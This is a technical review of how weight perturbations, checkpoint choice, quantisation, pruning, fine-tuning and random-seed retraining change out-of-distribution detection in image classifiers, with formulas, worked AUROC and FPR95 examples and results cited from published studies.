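# How small changes in a classifier's weights and training alter out-of-distribution detection

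## What an out-of-distribution detector takes from the classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained classifier comes from a different distribution than the training data. An OOD input is usually an image or a text whose true class is not among the classifier's known classes. Data from the training distribution is called in-distribution (ID). A standard classifier cannot reject an input. It always assigns its known classes probabilities that sum to one, and it can appear very confident even when the input is OOD. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

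A detector is a second rule, added to the classifier, that accepts or flags each input. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from a trained network without changing it. This makes them easy to add, but it also makes them depend on details of the network that its accuracy does not measure. *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023) reports that retraining a classifier with only a different random seed sometimes changed detection a great deal, even though accuracy hardly changed.

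Take a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Now show it pictures from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. No house number belongs to any of the ten classes, so a perfect detector would flag every SVHN picture and accept every CIFAR-10 picture. The detector gives each input x a score s, where higher means more in-distribution, and applies a threshold λ:

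accept x as ID if s(x; θ) ≥ λ, otherwise flag it as OOD.

The symbol θ stands for all the network's weights, often many millions of numbers. Most papers leave it out and write S(x), which causes no confusion when there is only one network. With two networks, the same street-number picture gets two scores, and one may be above the threshold while the other is below it.

### Five scores and where they come from

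Out-of-distribution detectors mainly use the outputs of the classifier's last two layers. The penultimate layer turns the image x into a list of numbers called features, written h(x). The ResNet-18 networks common in this work have 512 features. The last layer takes weighted sums of the features to produce one number per class, called the logits z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Logit-based detectors use only the logits or these probabilities, while feature-based detectors use h(x).

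Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the oldest of the five as a baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

s(x; θ) = maxⱼ exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

A detector can use the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted class. This works because that probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, even when it is high for both.

The maximum logit skips the conversion to probabilities:

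s(x; θ) = maxⱼ zⱼ

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. Such a classifier may split its probability for an ordinary dog photograph between two similar breeds, which lowers the MSP and makes a familiar image look out-of-distribution. In the paper's tests, the two scores performed almost identically on CIFAR-10. On a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit was better by almost ten points of AUROC, a measure of detection success defined below.

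The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits together:

s(x; θ) = T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a temperature, equal to 1 in the simplest case. The energy score is strictly the negative of the energy, so a high score still means ID. With T = 1, the logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Adding the same positive constant to every logit therefore raises the maximum logit and the energy score equally and leaves MSP unchanged.

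An invented example with ten classes shows how much these scores can disagree. Suppose a familiar image has logits of 12 for two similar classes and 0 for the other eight, while an unfamiliar image has one logit of 4 and nine of 0. MSP wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar, scoring it 0.86 against 0.50 for the familiar one. The maximum logit (12 for the familiar image and 4 for the unfamiliar one) and the energy score (about 12.7 and 4.2) rank them correctly. Liu and colleagues report a milder case from a real CIFAR-10 network, where MSP was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an SVHN image, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

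Feature-based detectors ask a more geometrical question, namely how far h(x) lies from the features of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μⱼ of each class and one covariance matrix C shared by all classes. Their Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average:

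s(x; θ) = maxⱼ −(h(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μⱼ)

The matrix C⁻¹ rescales the distance so that a deviation counts more in directions where the training features vary less. The score rests on the assumption that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on real features and rejected it. Their own score needs no such shape. They scale every feature vector to length one, giving u(x) = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖, and measure the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training example, u₍ₖ₎:

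s(x; θ) = −‖u(x) − u₍ₖ₎‖

For CIFAR-10 they use k = 50.

For both feature-based scores, the weights determine the features of the new input and also the reference, which is either the class averages and covariance or the stored training features. Anyone who changes the network has to recompute the reference. All five detectors also need a new threshold, since λ comes from the scores of ID data.

Two papers that report results for "Mahalanobis" may not be using the same rule. Lee and colleagues also describe a fuller version of the detector, which slightly alters the input and adds up weighted scores from many layers. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it raised AUROC from 93.92% to 99.14%. But when Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran a common benchmark in *OpenOOD v1.5*, their multi-layer version averaged 73.90% over four test sets that include SVHN, compared with 89.72% for the single-layer version.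 Tuning may explain part of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues list Lee's paper among those that used test samples to help choose settings.

Other detectors fall outside these five. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 21 detectors, including some that combine logits with features and some that use early layers or gradients.

### AUROC and FPR95

The most common measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

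With a few scores one can work it out by hand. Let four ID images score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four OOD images score 8, 4, 2 and 1. That makes 16 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID image with score 9 beats all four OOD images. Those with 7 and 6 beat three each, and the one with 3 beats two. The total is 12 wins out of 16, so AUROC is 75%. (A tie would count as half a win.)

AUROC is computed without a threshold, but a detector in use needs one to decide which inputs to accept. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Four ID images are too few to accept exactly 95%, so this example uses λ = 3, which accepts all four. That threshold also accepts the OOD images with scores 8 and 4, which gives a false positive rate of 50%.

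If a small change in the weights lowers the weakest ID image's score from 3 to 1.5 and leaves the other scores unchanged, that image outscores one OOD image instead of two, and AUROC falls to 11/16, or about 69%. The threshold must drop to 1.5, so three of the four OOD images pass and the false positive rate rises from 50% to 75%. The classifier may still label every ID image correctly. A single score has much less effect with a realistic number of images, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the lowest-scoring few per cent of ID data, while AUROC averages over all the scores.

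For the same reason, one detector can be better than another on FPR95 but worse on AUROC. On SVHN, Liu and colleagues found that using the energy score instead of MSP improved FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59% but slightly worsened AUROC, from 91.89% to 90.96%.

Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive. Zhang and colleagues use OOD rather than ID. This choice doesn't change AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. But the false positive rate becomes the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, so it shouldn't be compared directly with rates from papers that treat ID as positive.

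Published FPR95 results show the role of θ. MSP has no settings to tune, but when it was applied to CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it wrongly accepted 67.5% of the street numbers in Lee and colleagues' experiment, 59.7% in Sun and colleagues' and 48.5% in Liu and colleagues'. The three experiments used the same formula and datasets but different networks. The 19-point gap shows that the choice of detector and datasets does not by itself determine theFPR95. It does not measure the effect of any small change, because the networks differ in architecture as well as in training.

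### Near-OOD, far-OOD and the usual test sets

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to spot when they closely resemble the training data. Such inputs are called near-OOD, and those that plainly differ from the training data are called far-OOD. For a CIFAR-10 network, photographs of bottles and apples are near-OOD, while digits, textures and landscapes are far-OOD. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues defines the groups as follows.

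| Training data (ID) | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 is a companion dataset to CIFAR-10 with a hundred other classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Places365 contains scenes. ImageNet-1K is the standard large dataset, with a thousand classes and 1.2 million training images. SSB-hard contains images from 980 other categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO contains 5,879 images checked by hand.

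Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets for the CIFAR networks into near and far groups by content. ImageNet's thousand classes have no obvious line between similar and dissimilar content, so for ImageNet they sorted the test sets by how well detectors performed. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means "hard for the detectors they tried", and the lower scores there are not an independent finding. On ImageNet, MSP reached an AUROC of 76.02% on the near group and 85.23% on the far group. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, at 88.03% and 90.73%.

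*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a harder near-OOD set of 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's own validation set. The real subject of each image belongs to none of the thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". The paper tested eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, each with 21 detectors, and the best combination still accepted 64.4% of the images at the 95% threshold.

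Researchers test text classifiers in a similar way. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one on 15 newsgroup subjects and held out five more as OOD data, which MSP detected with an AUROC of only 75%. For a classifier trained on film reviews, MSP detected product reviews with an AUROC of 95%.

### Where the weights come from

Training begins with random weights, θ₀, and repeats one operation many thousands of times. The program draws a small batch of training examples, computes a loss (a number that measures how wrong the predictions are) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training data is an epoch, and the CIFAR networks in these studies often train for about 100 epochs. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, describe the process as one map applied over and over. With U for the update and ξₜ for everything random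 in step t, it reads:

θₜ = U(θₜ₋₁; ξₜ)

Training ends after n steps with the finished network, θₙ. A checkpoint is a copy of θₜ saved during training. The training recipe is the set of deliberate choices that make up U: the optimiser, the loss, the schedule for shrinking the step size, augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping images), and any regularisation that constrains the weights.

The remaining differences between training runs come from chance. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list its sources as the initial weights, the order of the training data, the augmentation applied to each image, and techniques such as dropout that switch off random parts of the network during training. A random seed fixes all of these, because it fixes the sequence of "random" numbers the computer generates. Two runs with the same seed can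 still end in different weights, because some low-level software for graphics processors gains speed by performing operations in an unpredictable way, which causes tiny rounding differences that the seed does not control. Users can prevent these differences only by switching the behaviour off, which slowed training by about 15% in the library Summers and Dinneen tested.

### Four kinds of change

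Each part of this description can change separately, which gives four kinds of change to a network.

The smallest change is a perturbation of the finished weights. In *Average of Pruning*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) add a small multiple α of a random direction d to the final weights θₙ, then measure detection again at θₙ + α·d without further training. This shows how steeply AUROC and FPR95 rise or fall near the trained weights.

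Choosing a neighbouring checkpoint from the same run, one epoch earlier or later, changes n. The two networks then differ by real training steps rather than random noise. Every project chooses a checkpoint, often based only on training loss or ID accuracy. Cheng and colleagues warn that a neighbouring checkpoint may detect OOD inputs much better or much worse.

A rerun with another seed keeps U and n but replaces θ₀ and all the ξₜ. The run-to-run spread is the variation in a detection metric across such reruns. How much a nudge differs from a rerun depends more on its timing than on its size. Kwok and colleagues copied a network partway through training, disturbed one copy and continued training both with identical randomness. Changing a single weight reliably drove the copies apart when done early enough, but not later in training. A nudge therefore amounts to a rerun if it comes at the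 start of training, but leaves the network very close to the original if it comes at the end.

The largest change is to the recipe, U itself. Krumpl and colleagues hold the architecture (ResNet-50) and the training data (ImageNet) fixed and compare 56 networks with different recipes. People make this change on purpose, unlike the other three, nearly always to improve accuracy or robustness and rarely with OOD detection in mind. Accuracy usually changes too, which makes the effect on detection harder to isolate.

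This order runs from the least to the most interference with training. The effect on detection does not necessarily increase in the same order, and an unlucky choice of checkpoint could well harm detection more than a new training recipe.

### Altered inputs and other test sets

Sensitivity to the weights is easy to confuse with vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to cause a mistake. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) keep the network fixed and search for the most damaging small change to the image. Such a change can make a detector accept a mailbox as familiar or reject an ordinary stop sign. With changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel, they raised the false positive rate of one CIFAR-10 detector by 95.5 percentage points. They study s(x + δ; θ), where an opponent picks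 δ, while Cheng and colleagues study s(x; θ + α·d), where d is not chosen to do harm. A detector could pass one test and fail the other. Ordinary benchmarks do not cover adversarial examples. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) points out that OpenOOD is limited to natural shifts and corruptions.

The other weakness is dependence on the choice of OOD data. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared well-known detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found none that was inherently better than the rest. The ranking of detectors can reverse even on a single network. In the experiment of Sun and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 9.24% of SVHN images (street numbers) and 83.50% of Places365 images (scenes), while the energy score accepted 54.41% and 42.77%. Rozumnyi and colleagues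 report a similar dependence for EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier. Even with the best detector for each test set, its false positive rate was 3.8 times as high on their images as on NINCO.

Detection results depend on the choice of OOD dataset, and much less on which of its images are sampled. Szyc and colleagues took different random subsets of the same OOD datasets and found that the results barely changed. Measuring sensitivity to the weights therefore requires keeping the OOD datasets fixed and changing only the network. A result obtained on SVHN alone may not hold on Places365.

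## Nudging finished weights and choosing a neighbouring checkpoint

The most direct test of a detector's sensitivity to the weights comes from Cheng and colleagues. They shifted the weights θ of a trained ResNet-18 to θ + α·d, where d is a random direction with one Gaussian number for each weight, and plotted AUROC and FPR95 for a range of step sizes α. They repeated this with ten directions.

The same step can be large for one layer and trivial for another. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged. But a random step of fixed size would then disturb the second layer a hundred times as much as the first, relative to its weights. Cheng and colleagues correct for this with a method that Li and colleagues published in 2018. It works filter by filter, where a filter is a small block of weights that responds to one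 pattern in the image. For each filter i, the method rescales the random numbers dᵢ to the same length as the filter's own weights θᵢ:

dᵢ ← dᵢ · ‖θᵢ‖ / ‖dᵢ‖

With α = 0.1, every filter moves by a tenth of its own length.

The plots have a narrow optimum at the trained weights, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that a small perturbation can change AUROC sharply. They don't give numbers for how much AUROC falls at a given α. Any network fails if its weights move far enough, and they don't plot accuracy along the same directions, so the experiment doesn't establish that detection fails before classification does.

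A random change to the weights is also a poor imitation of training. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the path that training follows. Testing whether real training steps disturb detection therefore requires saved checkpoints.

### Detection from one epoch to the next

Cheng and colleagues also followed a ResNet-18 through its training on CIFAR-10, using scene photographs from the LSUN dataset as OOD data. They describe three stages. At first, training and test error both fall and AUROC rises. Then training error approaches zero and test error keeps falling, but AUROC drops. In the last stage, test error is steady, while AUROC fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next.

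They found the same pattern with street numbers, textures and other scene collections as OOD data, and in a second network, WideResNet-28-10. The fluctuation remained when they replaced MSP with the energy score or ODIN, a refinement of MSP. The training schedule they describe lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, to a tenth of its initial value at epoch 100 and to a hundredth at epoch 150, out of 200. Any fluctuation in the last 50 epochs therefore comes from very small steps.

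*Unleashing Mask* (2023), by Zhu and colleagues, also reports the same decline in the middle of training. An intermediate checkpoint often detected OOD inputs better than the final one. For a CIFAR-10 network with the energy score, detection was best around epoch 60 of 100, although test loss was still falling. After that, the scores of ID and OOD inputs overlapped more and more.

The decline and the fluctuation cause different problems for anyone choosing a checkpoint. Stopping early could avoid the decline, with some loss of accuracy, but ID accuracy can't show when to stop because it favours later checkpoints, just as detection is getting worse. Researchers could use OOD data to choose when to stop, but they would then need different OOD data for the final test. Fluctuation is harder to avoid by stopping at the right time, because a good checkpoint may be right next to a bad one.

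Szyc and colleagues measured detection after every epoch for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet-v2, a smaller network, trained on CIFAR-100. They used seven detectors: the five defined earlier and two versions of the local outlier factor, which compares how densely training examples surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours. They stopped training once training loss had not fallen for ten epochs, which is a sensible rule for a classifier but is not based on detection performance.

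Accuracy barely changed over the last few dozen epochs. With SVHN as OOD data, the AUROC of all seven detectors fluctuated so strongly that their ranking changed. When the OOD images came from the other CIFAR dataset, AUROC was much steadier and the ranking stayed the same. Szyc and colleagues also present these results as curves without a summary number, and they tracked only one run of each network, so the evidence for steadier AUROC on near-OOD data comes from two runs. Cheng and colleagues can't confirm it, because the six OOD datasets they used for these curves are all far-OOD.

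### When a nudge changes detection

A little algebra helps to explain how the same weight change can affect detection of street numbers but not of other photographs. Let δ be a small change to the weights. To a first approximation, the score of an input x changes by

s(x; θ + δ) − s(x; θ) ≈ ∇s(x; θ) · δ

where the gradient ∇s lists how quickly the score changes with each weight. AUROC counts the pairs in which an ID input a scores above an OOD input b. After the change, such a pair is still in the right order if

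s(a; θ) − s(b; θ) + [∇s(a; θ) − ∇s(b; θ)] · δ > 0

The first part is a's original lead in score. The second is the difference between the two shifts, so detection changes only when δ moves ID and OOD scores differently. If δ moves all scores by the same amount, the second part is zero for every pair and AUROC does not change. FPR95 does not change either, provided someone resets the threshold.

How much it changes depends on how well separated the scores were to begin with. Suppose that ID scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and OOD scores follow one with mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out. The difference between a random ID score and a random OOD score is then also Gaussian. Its mean is the gap μ_in − μ_out and its variance is σ_in² + σ_out². AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

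AUROC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. For FPR95, the threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations below the ID mean, which gives

FPR95 = Φ( (1.645·σ_in − (μ_in − μ_out)) / σ_out )

With both standard deviations set to 0.7, the formulas give these values:

| Gap between the means | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84.4% | 58.6% |
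| 1.5 | 93.5% | 30.9% |
| 3.0 | 99.88% | 0.4% |
| 3.5 | 99.98% | 0.04% |

Widening the gap from 1.0 to 1.5 raises AUROC by nine points and lowers FPR95 by almost 28 points. Widening it from 3.0 to 3.5 raises AUROC by only a tenth of a point. A stable AUROC near 100% is therefore weak evidence that the scores are stable, because they could move a good deal with little effect on it. The table is only an illustration, since real scores are not exactly Gaussian and MSP scores in particular cluster just below 1.

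This kind of ceiling can't explain the steady near-OOD results of Szyc and colleagues, because AUROC on those pairs was well below 100%. It is more likely that the scores of both datasets in each pair shifted similarly. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of small photograph, so a training step may move their scores together, while scores for street numbers depend on other features and may move separately. Szyc and colleagues did not test this, but measuring how each dataset's scores shift between neighbouring checkpoints would.

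A shared shift can still harm a detector in use, because its threshold λ stays at the old value. In the case shown in the table's first row, lowering every score by 0.5 leaves AUROC at 84.4%, but the old threshold then rejects 17.6% of ID inputs instead of 5%. It also accepts 30.9% of OOD inputs instead of 58.6%, which might look like an improvement to someone who checked only that number. A changed network therefore needs a new threshold even if its AUROC is unchanged.

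### Quantisation

Engineers often nudge finished weights on purpose, usually to make a network smaller or faster. Quantisation stores each weight as a whole number with few bits, and often treats the activations (the values passed between layers) in the same way. To quantise a value w, the program computes

q = round(w / scale + zero point)

and later recovers an approximation, (q − zero point) × scale. Eight bits allow 256 different values and four bits allow only 16. Unless a weight lies outside the chosen range, it moves by at most half the distance between neighbouring values. That makes quantisation a nudge with a known maximum size.

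Suppose a small change to the weights shifts no detection score by more than ε. An ID input and an OOD input can then swap order only if their scores were within 2ε of each other. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, apply the same rule to search systems, which rank documents by their similarity to a query. They found that a quantised model can keep its classification accuracy and still change 14% to 46% of its top search results. They attribute the difference to training, because a classifier is trained to score the correct class well above every other class, while a search model is not trained to separate the best document from the second best.

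OOD detection resembles search in this respect. An ordinary classifier never sees OOD inputs in training, so nothing directly trains it to keep their scores away from ID scores. But the figures for search don't apply to the nearest-neighbour detector, even though it also looks up the closest stored examples. That detector uses the distance to the k-th neighbour, regardless of which training image that is. If no distance changes by more than ε, the k-th smallest distance can't either.

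Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct measurement, in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*. They quantised ten CLIP-like models using 16 methods and measured six post-hoc scores before and after. These models convert images and texts into comparable lists of numbers, so they can classify an image by matching it to the names of the classes, without any training on those classes. Three of the scores were MSP, energy and entropy, and the other three also use text.

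Among runs with 8-bit weights and activations that lost less than 2% of their accuracy, the average change in AUROC under each method lay between −3.4% and +0.8% for nine of the ten models. These are relative changes, so a 3.4% fall from an AUROC of 90% is about three points. Four-bit weights lowered AUROC more. Several of the nine models lost 4% or 5% of their AUROC under some methods, even in runs that kept their accuracy.

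The tenth model, ConvNeXt, gained between 2.5% and 18.3% from 8-bit quantisation. Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that rounding removes fine texture details that had made the model overconfident on OOD images. But the gain appears only in the runs selected for accuracy. Across all 8-bit runs, ConvNeXt's AUROC changed by between −2.6% and +0.1%. Selecting runs may have changed the mix of datasets or settings, so quantisation may not explain the whole gain.

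They also report that the gap between mean ID and mean OOD scores widened from 1.29 to 1.53 in successful 8-bit runs. If both standard deviations had stayed at 0.7, the Gaussian formula would predict a rise in AUROC from 90.4% to 93.9%. But nine of the ten models gained less than 1% or got worse, most likely because the scores also became more spread out. A 19% increase in the combined spread would cancel the effect of the wider gap, so the gap alone is a poor measure of detection.

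They also found that accuracy and AUROC were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.994) across 466,000 evaluations, with detection the more robust of the two. This goes against the idea that accuracy is a poor guide to detection. But the evaluations include models that quantisation had badly damaged, and a model that has lost most of its accuracy will usually detect poorly too. Including these models produces a strong overall correlation, so the result doesn't show that accuracy can predict the small differences in AUROC among models that still classify well.

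The study has other limits. Bouguerra and colleagues simulated low precision on ordinary hardware, and they left out the Mahalanobis detector because it needs ID data. None of their six scores measures the distance to stored training features. The results therefore provide little evidence about feature-based detectors, or about networks trained on a fixed set of classes such as CIFAR-10.

Engineers usually check a quantised model by its accuracy, but other recent work shows that this can miss real changes. In *Recti-Q* (2026), 4-bit quantisation hardly affected accuracy on ImageNet but lowered one model's accuracy on sketches by four points (DeiT-s). That experiment tested how well models label familiar objects in an unfamiliar style, not how well they detect OOD inputs. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (Kotla and Gomez, 2026) compares a network's outputs on the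 same mammograms before and after quantisation, without needing labels, to find cases where the quantised network has become unreliable. The same comparison applied to detection scores would show whether ID and OOD scores had shifted together or moved apart.

Earlier studies of quantisation and detection mostly concern variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct inputs without using classes. Engineers use them as separate detectors in robots and vehicles. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, converted three such detectors to 8 bits. All three became slightly worse, and the one they had designed lost more than classification accuracy typically does. They suspect that converting whole numbers back into decimals to compute the score added some of the error. A post-hoc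 detector computes its score differently, so their result is at most a hint about how quantisation would affect one.

### Pruning and short fine-tuning

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. Zeroing a few tiny weights changes the network only slightly, but practical pruning often removes most of the network. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2024) measured the effect at each level of pruning for an autoencoder that detects unusual brightness in a robot's camera images. The loss stayed about the same until roughly 60% of the network had been pruned, but AUROC dropped significantly after about 50%, so choosing the pruning level by loss alone would have made detection worse.

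Bansal and colleagues also found the reverse, where compression increased the loss without a matching fall in detection performance. They point out that detection can remain as good if the loss rises equally for all inputs, which is a practical example of the shared shift in the algebra above.

Cheng and colleagues compared several ways of pruning a ResNet-18 classifier in repeated rounds. Removing weights at random made detection worse. Removing the smallest weights worked better, especially when they then reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network. With that method, detection first improved as they removed more weights and then declined. Because of the retraining, this is much more than a small change to finished weights, and the experiment can't separate the effect of removing weights from the effect of retraining. It is mainly a test of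 pruning as a way to improve detection.

Some post-hoc detectors ignore part of a finished network when they compute the score, which avoids retraining. They usually keep the weights that contribute most on ID data. Xu and Yang (2024), in *ITP*, found that these weights can also produce overconfident outputs on OOD data, so they choose which weights to ignore separately for each input. This suggests that a weight's importance for classification does not reliably predict whether pruning it will help or harm detection. Poyatos, Molina and colleagues (2023), in *Multiobjective Evolutionary Pruning of Deep Neural Networks with Transfer Learning*, prune a network's last layers with detection as a separate goal alongside accuracy and size. They expect heavy pruning to weaken any detector that relies on those layers' activations.

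There is even less evidence on short fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished network, typically on new data or at a low learning rate. The most useful experiment would take one classifier, fine-tune it briefly for an ordinary reason, such as adding new images of the same classes, and run the same detector before and after. None of the studies here does exactly this, but they come close in three ways.

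*Unleashing Mask* briefly fine-tunes a network, using a mask that picks out unusual training examples, so that the network forgets them and recovers the better detection it had at an intermediate stage of training. Brief fine-tuning can therefore change detection substantially, but Zhu and colleagues designed theirs for that purpose. Bouguerra and colleagues fine-tuned some of their quantised models on 1,000 captioned images at a very low learning rate. Among the runs that kept their accuracy, the nine models other than ConvNeXt still showed only small changes in AUROC. However, these runs combined rounding with fine-tuning, so one could have hidden the effect of the other.

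The third comparison is between different models. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 94.3% for detecting CIFAR-10 images when CIFAR-100 is the ID data. The paper used DINOv3-L, a large image model, with its weights unchanged. The result is close to those of earlier models that other researchers fine-tuned on the ID classes. Good near-OOD detection therefore doesn't require fine-tuning, but because the models and detectors differ, the comparison doesn't show how fine-tuning DINOv3-L would affect its detection.

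## Retraining with a different random seed

Two networks trained from different random seeds share only the training recipe and the data, whereas neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training and a quantised model stays close to the network it came from.

A seed is a whole number, such as 0 or 42, that fixes the random choices in training, including the initial weights and the order of the images. Seeds 1 and 2 give choices as unrelated as those from seeds 1 and 1,000. Nobody can tell in advance which seed will produce a good detector.

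### No source of chance is negligible

Summers and Dinneen compared the sources of randomness in training by giving each its own seed, except for rounding differences in the graphics software, which have no seed and which they could only switch on or off. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 a hundred times with different initial weights, keeping the data order, the augmentation and the behaviour of the software the same. They then did another hundred runs in which only the data order changed, and so on for the other sources and for combinations of them, training 700 networks in all.

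Every source of randomness had almost the same effect. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points for the initial weights, 0.25 for the data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for rounding. With all four varying together, it was 0.26. If the four effects were independent and additive, it would have been about 0.47.

Despite these small numbers, the networks differed considerably. Each network labelled about 90% of the test images correctly, but two networks from different runs gave different labels to 10.7% of the images. Accuracy hardly changed because the number of images that only the first network got right was about the same as the number that only the second got right.

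Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They changed the last bit of one weight in the first layer, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and left everything else identical. In one such pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. The finished networks were again almost equally accurate, at 90.0% and 90.12%. Across a hundred runs, each with a random one-bit change, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points and pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of images. That is nearly as much variation as all the other sources produced together.

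The one-bit result explains why the sources have such similar effects. A new data order or a rounding difference changes the weights by more than one bit within a few steps, so training amplifies it at least as much. The amplification needs a hidden layer. In a linear model, a one-bit change never altered a test prediction, but adding one hidden layer brought the instability back. On MNIST, one-bit changes produced about half as much disagreement as all sources together (0.30% of images against 0.56%). On ImageNet, with 20 runs of a ResNet-18, the two figures were nearly equal at 20.6% and 20.7%.

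Giving two runs the same initial weights doesn't make them comparable if anything else differs. Even rerunning a program with the same seed can produce about as much variation as changing the seed, unless the researcher turns off the software's rounding differences.

Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let one source of randomness vary, and still got nearly the full variation in accuracy. This is compatible with the finding of Kwok and colleagues that a single tiny perturbation matters only early in training, because Summers and Dinneen changed something at every remaining step, which disturbs training far more than one perturbation does.

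All these measurements are of accuracy and predictions on familiar images. They show that varying any chance factor produces a noticeably different network, but they don't measure how much OOD detection differs between such networks.

### Ten seeds and seven detectors

Szyc and colleagues measured this by training a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times and a MobileNet-v2 on CIFAR-100 ten times, changing only the seed, and running the same seven detectors on every network. The ResNets' accuracy averaged 92.73%, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. With SVHN as OOD data, the detectors' AUROC on these networks varied as follows.

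| Detector | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation | Best minus worst run | Rank among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 85.77% | 1.09 | 3.28 | 1st to 3rd |
| Maximum logit | 84.35% | 1.51 | 4.76 | 1st to 5th |
| Energy | 84.27% | 1.52 | 4.77 | 2nd to 6th |
| Local outlier factor (Euclidean) | 82.96% | 7.03 | 27.81 | 1st to 4th |
| Mahalanobis | 78.30% | 6.29 | 23.01 | 4th to 7th |
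| k-th nearest neighbour | 76.84% | 14.89 | 50.02 | 1st to 7th |
| Local outlier factor (cosine) | 70.80% | 6.30 | 22.39 | 6th to 7th |

AUROC can't exceed 100%, so a range of 50.02 points means the worst nearest-neighbour result was below 50%. The detector therefore did no better than guessing with at least one seed, even though that network classified about as well as the other nine. The same detector ranked first of the seven with one seed and last with another, so researchers who trained only one network could have published either result in good faith.

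FPR95, calculated here from the true negative rates that Szyc and colleagues list, varied just as much. The nearest-neighbour detector averaged 80.7%, and its best and worst runs were 46.7 points apart. MSP averaged 74.5%, with a range of 7.5 points. The Euclidean local outlier factor had the best average, 62.3%, but a range of 50 points.

The variation between seeds also depended on the OOD data. With CIFAR-100 in place of SVHN, the three logit-based detectors had standard deviations of only 0.42 points and kept the same order in all ten runs: energy, maximum logit, MSP. This supports what the epoch-by-epoch curves suggested, that near-OOD results are steadier, but only for the logit-based detectors on this network. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors still had standard deviations of 7.68 and 6.84 points.

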